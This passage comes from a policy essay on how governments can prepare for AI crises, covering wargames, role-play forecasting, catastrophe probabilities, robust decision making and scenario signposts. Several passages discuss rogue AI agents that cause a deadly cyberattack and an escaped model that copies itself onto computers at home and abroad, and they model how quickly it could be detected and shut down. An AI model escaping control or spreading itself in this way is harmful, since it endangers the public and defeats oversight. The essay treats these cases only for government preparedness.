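RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes earlier uses of this format, called "The Day After", to study nuclear proliferation and information warfare. By October 2025, RAND had run nine AI scenarios a total of 52 times, with more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven of RAND. RAND now says on its page *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run "hundreds" of these simulations. Girven describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

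Two later reports cover different crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario involving an AI-designed virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where senior officials played cabinet members.

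| Exercise | Crisis | What players wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots: 6 runs | China starts a huge AGI programme, then an American company claims to have AGI | A way to check claims about AI, and a framework for working with AI companies |
| Robot Insurgency: 4 runs, 50 players | A cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, then proves to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents | Fast identification of the attacker, backups for infrastructure, and a response plan |
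| Viral Uplift: 10 runs, 119 players | An accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons | Above all, biological surveillance and early warning |
| European exercises: 3 runs, 15–20 officials each | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, then a downloadable rival appears with few safeguards | Agreed crisis thresholds and independent testing of AI models |

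Robot Insurgency comes closest to the incident that the minister's AI response unit would handle. In the first turn, nobody knew who had launched the attack. Players thought a Chinese attack would be an act of war and would require moves to deter China elsewhere, such as around Taiwan, while an attack by a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Since they could not do both, they looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

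Players in all four runs wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted the government could. The government would need to know which machines were in use and get help from the companies that made or ran them, including some abroad. One group also realised that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the communications needed to organise a response. The minister's officials could easily miss that problem if they only listed the unit's legal powers.

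In the European exercises, the government had publicly funded the developer of FlowGPT, the model that criminals were using. Restricting the model meant admitting a failure and damaging a national champion. Officials also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. A minister could easily avoid that debate by setting a threshold in advance.

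American and European players both wanted governments to be able to assess AI models independently. Their agreement is somewhat encouraging, but the format makes this kind of answer likely. The scenarios withhold important information, and RAND's notetakers look specifically for capabilities and plans that players want. In the pandemic scenario, players predictably prioritized biological surveillance. Players also don't have to pay for what they ask for, so a finance ministry can't use their requests to decide how much to spend on surveillance and how much on the response unit.

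As a better test, Smith and colleagues may give players in future runs some of the missing capabilities, such as fast identification of an attacker, and see whether the response improves.

### A game with rival teams

In the exercises above, the events of the second turn are written in advance, so players can't prevent them by making better decisions in the first turn. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere developed *Intelligence Rising*, a game that gives players more control. Two teams play governments, typically those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

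Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and divides its research effort among AI technologies. Teams commit to their moves before seeing the others' choices, and can keep some moves secret. A facilitator then works out the results from dice rolls and each team's budget and military, cyber and diplomatic strength. When a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, another dice roll determines whether that AI is safe.

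*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Each facilitator separately listed recurring events. The three then sorted their lists into 12 groups, with help from a colleague who had not facilitated the games.

Companies usually raced each other, stressing safety to governments but often neglecting it internally. They tended to side with their home governments, although American companies deceived theirs more often than Chinese ones did. Theft of AI models or research secrets was very common. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from reaching the most advanced AI. Teams agreed to slow down or develop that AI jointly in only a few games, and they often broke those agreements.

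Some recurring patterns come from the rules. The designers made companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early, so the games provide little evidence that real governments would react late. The American team finds it harder to nationalise a company partly because facilitators require extra checks, for instance to represent opposition in Congress. These assumptions may be sensible, but playing the game can't confirm them.

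More surprisingly, no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, even though facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. If each game had a 7% chance of such a delay, 43 games in a row without one would happen only about 4% of the time. But this calculation applies only to *Intelligence Rising*, where teams have victory conditions to meet and players face no real danger if the dice go badly. Some teams did pause before anyone had reached the most advanced level, and those games often went better.

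The players were also unusual. At least 39 of the 43 games included people working in AI development or governance, or training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very concerned about AI risk. Most players came from Europe or the United States, so when the Chinese team behaved more responsibly than the American one, that may mainly reflect how Westerners imagine China.

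Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge their own influence on the results. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, compared notes between games and co-wrote the study. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks, and the facilitators themselves became more worried about war over AI as they ran it. They may have learned something real, or come to find war more plausible after seeing it so often in the games, as Tetlock's experts did with the futures they imagined.

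The game's record as a forecast is mixed. In 2019 its designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would consider the possibility. Real progress turned out closer to the game's pace than to the designers' expectations. But they built the game around large technology companies, and start-ups went on to develop many of the best systems.

### Finding gaps and counting outcomes

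A single run can reveal a gap that officials can check afterwards. For example, if nobody in the exercise knows who could order a cloud company to shut down machines, a government lawyer can find out whether anyone has that power. The check is necessary because players can be mistaken about what already exists. In Robot Insurgency, 33 of the 50 players were analysts rather than current or former officials, and they may not have known every power that departments have.

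Counting outcomes is much less informative. Many players in Robot Insurgency thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively because the AI agents had already spread so far, but the designers had decided how far they spread. Changing a few sentences in the briefing could have made the crisis manageable, and more runs would not show which version was more realistic. RAND also adjusted the scenario between runs, so the four groups did not face exactly the same problem.

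An exercise that goes well can also give false reassurance. The minister's unit might perform perfectly against a model that copies itself onto British computers, but fail against one that uses computers abroad. Running several scenarios would help, but only with problems the designers had thought of.

### Can role-playing predict real decisions?

Before New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, managers at a rival company, Contact Energy, played the roles of the new competitors in simulations. The results differed so much from what the managers expected that they ignored them. This hurt the company, and a manager later said the exercise had "already foretold the future". Green (2002) describes the case in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* and tests the method on six other real cases.

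In one of these, a pay dispute between nurses and hospital management, groups of five played two managers, two union representatives and a mediator. They negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time, and Green treated the result as a forecast of what the real parties had done. Other volunteers read the same material and picked the most likely decision from a list, as did 21 game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts:

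| Dispute | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Proposed deal between a manufacturer and a distributor | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| Steel company's investment | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| Drug company's policy on a disputed drug | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
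| Nurses' pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

The people using unaided judgement were mostly students, but experts did not do much better. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, experts who used no formal method were right about a third of the time, compared with 62% for role-play. Experts who systematically compared each dispute with similar past cases managed 45%. Some game theorists might have done badly because the disputes did not suit their methods, so *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) added three disputes of a kind they preferred. Across eight disputes, the game theorists were right 31% of the time and role-players 62%.

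People apparently predict decisions in a dispute better by acting it out than by imagining the other side's position. For *Role Thinking*, Green and J. Scott Armstrong asked 27 naval postgraduates and 103 students to think carefully about each party's role in nine disputes before predicting the decision. The postgraduates were right 31% of the time and the students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups that acted out the same disputes were right 60% of the time.

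These differences are large, but the evidence has weaknesses. Green's statistical tests treat every forecast as independent, although all forecasts of the same dispute share one correct answer. Counting disputes instead is safer. Role-play beat unaided judgement in all six disputes, which would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time if the methods were equally good. It beat the game theorists in five of the six, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about 11% of the time.

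The studies also overlap, because Green took four of the six disputes, and much of the data on them, from Armstrong's earlier research. Armstrong then argued in a commentary, *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), that the study's design had favoured the game theorists, so role-play's advantage was probably larger than the study found. Green considered other commentators' objections in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) and stood by the conclusion. That conclusion would be more convincing if researchers with no stake in the method had repeated the work.

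Forecasters also had an easier task than a government would have in an AI crisis. They chose from a short list of outcomes that included the right answer, and a government would have no such list. The people who wrote the descriptions could also already know how the dispute had ended. For the drug case, Armstrong invented some details to make the company's behaviour look more extreme.

RAND's exercises most resemble the steel and drug cases, in which everyone played a member of the same organisation. Role-play did well on both, so an exercise with American officials might help predict what an American committee would recommend. But when the players discuss how China would respond, they are only imagining its position, a method that barely beat guessing in Green and Armstrong's study. *Intelligence Rising* has people playing both sides, though its facilitators decide much of what follows from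 their moves.

The minister could use role-play for a narrower question, such as whether a cloud company would obey the response unit's request to shut down machines. Several separate groups could play the unit and the company without being told what result to expect. The minister might learn that companies usually refuse until they see a court order. Green estimated that ten role-plays would cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, most of it spent describing the situation.

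### Language models as players

Language models could make it cheap to run such games thousands of times, if they behaved enough like the people they replaced. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 trial at George Mason University's National Security Institute. Fifteen defence attachés and other senior military representatives from NATO countries played the alliance, and ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, and the game's five turns covered about a day.

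When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic oil and staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. In response, some NATO players wanted to press on while others urged restraint. The attachés and outside experts on Russia judged much of the model's behaviour realistic.

They also found the model too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat, and it raised the pressure step by step where real Russian leaders might have acted suddenly and disproportionately. At one point it proposed an Arctic environmental conference that seemed to serve no Russian aim. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the model's instructions, which penalised escalation, and partly to its training on large amounts of reasoned text. These causes can't be separated because the trial had no version without the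 penalty.

The trial also had no human team playing Russia in the same crisis, so it can't show whether people would have been more realistic. Newer models might also play differently. If a model wrongly treats Russia as cautious, running a thousand games will measure that bias more precisely but won't correct it.

A fairer test would copy Green's method. Models and people would role-play the same disputes, and researchers would compare both sets of decisions with what happened. The disputes would have to end after the models were trained, because the training data might otherwise include the outcomes.

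## How can one choose when the probabilities are disputed?

People who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe can still agree on a plan if it is the best one across the whole range of their estimates. If no plan is best across that range, they can compare how plans perform in many different futures, although choosing and counting those futures tends to reintroduce unstated probabilities.

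### The case against catastrophe probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should disregard numerical estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. One reason is the lack of similar past events to supply a base rate. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a civilisation-ending asteroid impact without having observed one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones should occur. There is no comparable theory of technological progress, or of how people might lose control of an AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" because forecasters have only their own judgement to rely on.

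In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, but few had changed their minds.

A good track record would not show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take around a trillion questions for the Brier score to reveal the better forecaster reliably. The figure is so large partly because separate sets leave a lot of room for luck. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, but that is still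 far more than anyone could ask. (The earlier figure of about 400 questions was lower because every one of them concerned a rare event.)

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, and because scoring rules may push numbers up. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. Reporting the average, about 3.4%, gives the best expected score, although the middle estimate is only 0.1%. Readers who take 3.4% as the forecaster's typical guess would be misled. But a minister comparing average losses needs the average probability, so reporting it isn't a bias for that purpose.

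Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies specifically to governments. A company can act on a hunch, but a government that restricts downloadable models has to justify the restriction to people who would have benefited from them. They think a government should not limit anyone's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They do not object to forecasts of AI milestones, and they recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

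### Doing without a number

The standard reply is that declining to act already implies a low probability, as with the minister's response unit. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader commented below their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a good policy should also help if the risk is high.

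The essay places the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle for deciding which side loses when the evidence is poor, but it is not evidence that the risk is low.

Changes in a forecast can also be useful, even when people doubt the probability itself. On Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February. An official could have acted on the rise without believing that either figure was exact. This works less well for forecasts of extinction by AI, because people disagree about which events should raise or lower the estimate.

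Nassim Taleb proposes taking precautions against extreme events instead of forecasting them, even if this means many false alarms. But Taleb and colleagues admit that some claims of risk are frivolous. Tetlock and colleagues reply that without some judgement of probability to tell these from serious claims, anyone with a frightening story could veto a technology. People have told such stories about things as different as genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider.

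Tetlock and colleagues propose a division of labour in which forecasters get better at telling real threats from harmless cases and officials decide how many false alarms to accept. By their rough figures, a government that wants to catch 99% of real threats would get false alarms on 90% of harmless cases with superforecasters and 96% with ordinary forecasters, so better forecasters help little at that level of caution. They help more when a government can tolerate some misses. Tetlock and colleagues also ask what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and whether the president would have been more likely to act if the briefers had a measured track record.

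Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that a forecast of catastrophe already includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it, a problem that better forecasting would not solve. If the chance of an asteroid disaster is close to zero because space agencies would deflect the asteroid, the low probability is no reason to stop funding deflection. With AI, "no prevention" is even harder to define, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them.

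### When the dispute does not matter

The minister can largely avoid this last problem by attaching the probability to something that British policy hardly affects, such as the worldwide pace of AI progress. Suppose the minister has three options. Waiting costs nothing now. Core preparation names a lead department and passes the necessary laws. Full preparation adds a large technical team and constant monitoring. The table shows invented losses in billions of pounds, including the cost of the preparation itself, where p is the probability of rapid progress:

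| Plan | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 200 | 200p |
| Core preparation | 5 | 100 | 5 + 95p |
| Full preparation | 30 | 40 | 30 + 10p |

The expected loss is the average of the two losses, weighted by their probabilities. For core preparation it is 5(1 − p) + 100p, or 5 + 95p. Core preparation has a lower expected loss than waiting when:

5 + 95p < 200p, so p > 5/105 ≈ 4.8%

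It has a lower expected loss than full preparation when:

5 + 95p < 30 + 10p, so p < 25/85 ≈ 29.4%

An expert who puts the chance of rapid progress at 6% and another who puts it at 25% should therefore both choose core preparation, so the minister can decide without waiting for them to agree on the probability. If the true probability is just outside the range, a mistake costs fairly little. At 35%, for example, core preparation has an expected loss of £38.25 billion, compared with £33.5 billion for full preparation.

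The agreement depends on having a middle option. If the minister could only wait or prepare fully, the break-even probability would be 30/190, or about 15.8%, and the two experts' estimates would fall on opposite sides of it. Designing a better compromise may do more to settle such a dispute than improving the forecast.

The agreement also depends on the losses, which people can dispute as much as the probabilities. If the loss from rapid progress after core preparation were £150 billion instead of £100 billion, core preparation would be best only if the probability of rapid progress were between 9.1% and 18.5%. The first expert would then want to wait and the second would want full preparation.

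A table like this also works only if the minister can list the possible futures. *'We simply do not know'*, an article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, distinguishes uncertainty about probabilities from ignorance, in which people do not even know what kinds of harm they face. If a harm is missing from the table, the minister cannot account for it by changing p.

### Rules that ignore probability

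Minimax regret is a rule for choosing without any probabilities. To get each plan's regret in a given future, the planner subtracts the smallest loss in that column of the table above. The rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest:

| Plan | Regret if slow | Regret if rapid | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Core preparation | 5 | 60 | 60 |
| Full preparation | 30 | 0 | 30 |

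Under minimax regret, the minister would choose full preparation whatever the probability of rapid progress. Even if it were one in 1,000, the minister would spend about £30 billion to avoid an expected loss of £0.2 billion. This is the main reason critics call the rule too cautious.

Maximin, an older rule, is to choose the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. It also favours full preparation here, because £40 billion is the smallest of the three worst losses. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. He finds it attractive sometimes, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, but checking this requires at least a rough idea of their probability.

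Minimax regret is less extreme than maximin because it counts the cost of unnecessary precautions. If full preparation lost £70 billion under slow progress, its largest regret would be £70 billion, and the minimax regret choice would switch to core preparation, whose largest regret is £60 billion. The maximin choice would still be full preparation, because its worst loss would be £70 billion, compared with £100 billion for core preparation.

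But minimax regret is easy to manipulate. Suppose a department that dislikes full preparation proposes a fourth plan, to subsidise AI companies and drop all safety checks, which would gain £40 billion under slow progress and lose £250 billion under rapid progress. Every other plan's regret under slow progress rises by £40 billion. The largest regret is now £160 billion for waiting, £60 billion for core preparation, £70 billion for full preparation and £210 billion for the new plan. The rule therefore switches from full to core preparation, even though the original three plans are unchanged and nobody would adopt the fourth.

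### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND developed a more flexible method, robust decision making, around 2000. One of them, Robert Lempert, argues that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and even dangerous on problems such as climate change, and that analysts should aim for better decisions instead (Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*). *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly concludes that governments cannot rely on a single forecast of AI progress to 2030.

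The method starts with a proposed plan. In an invented example, the minister proposes a response unit that can deal with an escaped AI model running on no more than 1,000 computers.

Analysts then test the plan across many futures. Suppose the model starts on ten computers and the number doubles every one, two or four days. Someone notices after three, six or 12 days, and shutting the computers down takes another two days if they are in Britain or ten if they are abroad. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 futures. The model passes 1,000 computers after about 6.6 doublings, and the unit finishes the shutdown before then, and so succeeds, in 10 of the 18.

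Next, they look for what the failures have in common. All eight occur when the number of computers doubles every one or two days, and five of the eight involve computers abroad.

The minister can now revise the plan. An agreement with foreign cloud companies that cut the delay from ten days to two would raise the number of successes from 10 to 12. Monitoring that always detected the copying within three days would raise it to 15, and with both changes the plan would succeed in all 18. A minister who had been thinking mainly about legal powers might therefore look at monitoring first.

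Finally, the minister sets signposts and decides in advance what to do when one appears. For example, the unit might hire more monitoring staff if a laboratory test showed that a model could double its number of copies in two days or less.

None of these steps used the probability that a model escapes. The minister would still need at least a rough idea of it to decide whether the extra monitoring was worth its cost.

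Real analyses use computer models with many more uncertainties. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a study from 2000 in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a combination of the two. They tested the policies in 1,611 futures and identified the five uncertainties that mattered most. They introduced probabilities only after that, to work out what someone would have to believe for each policy to be the better choice. The combination was better if serious climate damage and certain market failures both had at least a moderate probability. Like the 4.8% to 29.4% range, this kind of result can help people who will never agree on a forecast.

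The method may also preserve information that a single number leaves out. In *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, Popper (2022) points out that junior staff often know how shaky a piece of intelligence is, but the summaries that reach their leaders omit most of this. Expressing the uncertainty as a probability might also leave it out. A leader could probably do more with a warning that the response unit fails when copies double every two days.

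However, the choice of futures can become political. According to Popper, once the American armed services had negotiated an approved set of planning scenarios, they were reluctant to change it, partly because a new scenario might weaken the case for one service's programmes. Popper works at RAND, which may explain why he prefers its method, but his example shows a risk for anyone who uses it.

### Hidden probabilities

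A robust plan is supposed to do well in a wide range of futures, and Mogensen and Thorstad ask how anyone can measure that range without assigning probabilities. Scoring the response unit at 56% because it succeeds in 10 of 18 futures treats those futures as equally likely. If the analysts had also included a doubling time of eight days, the unit would have succeeded in all six additional futures, and its score would have risen to 16 of 24, or 67%, without any improvement in the plan.

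A possible reply is to test plans against a range of probabilities instead of a range of futures. Exactly one future will happen, so a count of futures behaves like a probability. But if the evidence is too thin to support any particular probability, there may be no correct one. Counting the probabilities at which a plan does well would then imply nothing about which is likely to be right. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this reply is. Researchers who use robust decision making often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that they think a correct one exists. Most analysts also count futures, and the reply does not help them.

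Even if the reply works, somebody has to choose the range of probabilities, and that choice can change which plan does better. Suppose the minister accepts any plan whose expected loss is within £10 billion of the best. Full preparation passes for every p above about 18%, and core preparation for every p below about 41%. Across all values from 0% to 100%, full preparation does better, passing for about 82% of them against 41% for core preparation. But if the experts' estimates run only from 2% to 40%, core preparation passes for the whole range and full preparation for about 59% of it.

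It is probably better not to count futures at all. Mogensen and Thorstad quote Lempert and colleagues, who say the method "does not determine the best strategy" but identifies a few important trade-offs. The finding that the response unit fails against fast copying holds however many slow-copying futures the analysts included. The minister must still judge how likely fast copying is, but forecasters can test that in a laboratory much more easily than they can test a forecast of extinction.

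If planners count futures, they should count those in which a plan is good enough, not those in which it is best. Suppose core preparation is best in 60 futures and full preparation in 40. If an official splits core preparation into two nearly identical versions, each may be best in only 30, and full preparation wins with 40. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to vote-splitting in elections, which voters can avoid if they can approve of more than one candidate.

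There is little evidence on whether robust decision making leads to better results than other methods. Mogensen and Thorstad note that researchers developed it recently for decisions whose effects will take decades to appear, and that existing evaluations mostly study how people use and perceive the tools.

### Planning for capabilities instead of forecasts

The August 2026 pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, described earlier, applied some of these ideas to AI crises. Its 28 scenarios came from four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each class the researchers chose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone intended the harm or an AI system acted without human approval, which allowed up to eight scenarios per class.

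This structure makes the planners' choices visible, though it can't make them neutral. Mengesha and colleagues cite 15 American planning scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism. This emphasis skewed the list of capabilities that officials derived from the scenarios.

They described each capability as an action and a target, such as cutting off access to a deployed model. For 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, they judged whether each scenario called for it, whether a government could improvise it and whether anything could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. They then compared five rules for setting priorities:

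| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No regret | It is at least partly effective, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | It is at least partly effective, and costs only money and effort |
| No substitute | It is at least partly effective, and nothing could replace it |
| Worst case | The same as "no substitute", but only in scenarios that threaten human existence |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |

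Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. If a fuller study confirmed this, a government could start on both before agreeing how cautious to be. The exception was the "decisive only" rule, under which mobilising institutions counted in about one of the 28 scenarios and containing deployed models counted in about nine, more than any other capability.

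The agreement between the other four rules is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four use the same ratings and require a capability to be at least partly effective. A capability that is moderately useful in many scenarios will therefore tend to do well under all of them. The rule with a stricter test of effectiveness produced a different result. None of the rules accounts for price, so a £1 million capability and a £1 billion one get the same score for side effects if both require only money and effort.

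The small number of ratings is a limit, but the mix of scenarios may matter more. Mengesha and colleagues gave every scenario equal weight, and acknowledge that the library's make-up therefore acts as a hidden weighting. When several scenarios fitted the same combination of answers, they kept the most severe. Every scenario could happen in at least two of the British government's five worlds for 2030, but most fit "Take-Off" better than "Slow Burn". Someone who expects slow progress could reasonably want a different ranking. Weighting the scenarios by likelihood would address this, but would bring back the forecasts that the method is meant to avoid.

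Governments also can't use the ratings to decide when to invest or how to divide money between threats, but the ratings do support some cheap first steps. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking the government's existing contacts with AI companies, suppliers and allies. They cite research by Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic instead of beforehand. These steps probably pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test of being worthwhile even if the risk is negligible.

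More expensive preparations are harder to justify without a probability, and the pilot suggests that partial preparation may achieve little. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. Core preparation might then reduce the minister's loss from rapid progress only from £200 billion to £190 billion. It would beat waiting only if p were above 33%, and full preparation only if p were below 14%, so it would never be the best plan. The minister would again have to choose between waiting and full preparation. The break-even probability would be 15.8%, so the experts at 6% and 25% would disagree about what to do.

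## Can scenarios and forecasts be combined, and does it help?

Forecasters can use scenarios to choose which questions to ask, and planners can then use the forecasts to judge which scenario is arriving. Several research groups have tried this, but no published trial seems to show that the combination produces more accurate forecasts or better decisions than either method alone. The best argument for it is theoretical. In the minister's case, an early sign of rapid AI progress could be worth billions of pounds if it came in time to act on.

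### Scenarios that supply the questions

The best-known proposal is Scoblic and Tetlock's *A Better Crystal Ball*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 and in the forecasting journal *Foresight* in 2021. Scenarios can cover so many futures that officials don't know which to prepare for, while a forecasting question precise enough to have a definite answer is usually too narrow to guide policy. Scoblic and Tetlock therefore suggested writing a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario, whose answers would be early signs that the scenario was unfolding. Planners would then watch whether the forecasts in a cluster were moving together.

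They used RAND's four scenarios for China in 2050 as an example. Their questions for "Triumphant China" included whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Neither happened, but the absence of a signpost that was unlikely even under the scenario is only weak evidence against it. If such growth had a 5% chance when China was on its way to triumph and a 1% chance otherwise, a "yes" would have multiplied the odds of triumph by five, while a "no" multiplies them by 0.95/0.99, a drop of about 4%.

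Forecasts have an advantage over a traditional list of warning signs because they can change before anything happens. If forecasters raised the chance of China taking Taiwan from 10% to 20%, the US Navy could respond before an attack. Setting the questions in advance also makes it harder for analysts to treat every event as a sign of the future they expect. But analysts may still choose the wrong events to forecast. Axios' *A new science of prediction* notes that journalists ignored the 2012 paper describing the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which won its discoverers a Nobel Prize eight years later.

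*Foresight* printed six commentaries with the article. Several doubted that the two methods could be combined under deep uncertainty, since it may be possible to quantify risk but not uncertainty. Two others, by Roy Batchelor and Stefan de Kok, discussed scenarios with probabilities in finance and supply planning, where there is far more past data than there is for advanced AI. In their reply, *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021), Tetlock and Scoblic still defended combining the two methods.

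The objection is only partly fair, because the proposal assigns probabilities to near-term events rather than to whole scenarios. But anyone who treats a signpost as evidence for a scenario must also judge how likely the signpost would be under each scenario, and nobody has a track record of making those judgments.

### The climate dispute

Climate researchers had a similar argument in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions without saying which were more likely, and then used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that officials needed to know how likely the top of that range was, and that they would make their own guesses if the experts did not tell them.

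Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on choices people have not yet made, so scientists can't estimate their probabilities as they would for a natural process. They feared that expert guesses would give a false impression of knowledge.

Later events gave Schneider some support. Many researchers treated RCP8.5, a later scenario with very high emissions and no stated probability, as "business as usual". In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading because emissions that high had become unlikely. But Grübler and Nakicenovic also had a point, because any probability of high emissions includes a guess about policy, which is what many readers of the scenarios are trying to decide. The same is true of forecasts of AI catastrophe.

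### Early attempts

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, tried a simple version of Tetlock's idea. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) described three scenarios for 2025, based on whether tensions between the United States and China rose and whether the AI industry boomed. They left out a fourth, with lower tensions and a declining industry, because they and the experts they consulted thought it unlikely.

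They listed trends that would lead to each scenario, found statistics to measure them, and asked a crowd to forecast the statistics. They then measured how far the crowd expected each statistic to depart from its historical trend. For example, the crowd forecast $505 billion of trade between the two countries in 2021, $142 billion below the trend. Dividing that gap by the trend's confidence interval of $156 billion gives a departure of about 0.9.

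The table shows the average departure for each trend and the direction each scenario required:

| Trend | Departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tensions | +0.6 | Up | Down | Up |
| Defence spending on AI research | +0.2 | Up | Down | Up |
| Commercial spending on AI research | +0.2 | Down | Up | Up |
| Migration of skilled workers | −0.3 | Down | Up | Not used |
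| Remote technology work | +5.2 | Flat or down | Up | Not used |

Page and colleagues concluded that "Virtually Integrated" was the least likely of the three scenarios. It matched only two of the five trends, while "Domestic & Securitized" matched three and "Tense Economic-Security Balance" matched all three of its own. Page and colleagues chose not to combine the trends into a score for each scenario, because they thought this would magnify errors. But adding up the departures, and subtracting those in the wrong direction, gives "Virtually Integrated" the highest score, at 4.3, compared with 1.0 for "Tense Economic-Security Balance" and −4.3 for "Domestic & Securitized". This result depends almost entirely on remote work, which had surged during the pandemic.

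By 2025 the AI industry was booming and tensions were high, so "Tense Economic-Security Balance" was the closest match. The project had named it as one of two front-runners among its three scenarios. That is a mild success, since picking two of the three at random would have included it two-thirds of the time.

CSET's *Crowd Performance Analysis* looked at the first 16 of these statistical questions to resolve and found early signs that the crowd could tell when a trend would break. It did not test whether the trends were good indicators of the scenarios.

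Staff at the Institute for Security and Technology instead started by imagining worst cases. For *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), they worked out which trends would have to converge to produce those outcomes, then wrote questions about the trends with Metaculus. This is a sensible way to look for warning signs, but a set that contains only worst cases may make those cases seem more likely to forecasters, as support theory predicts.

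### Conditional trees

A conditional tree is a more systematic way to find signposts. An expert names events that would greatly change their estimate of a distant outcome, and can then name further events that would matter if the first ones happened. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and turned their answers into 75 questions.

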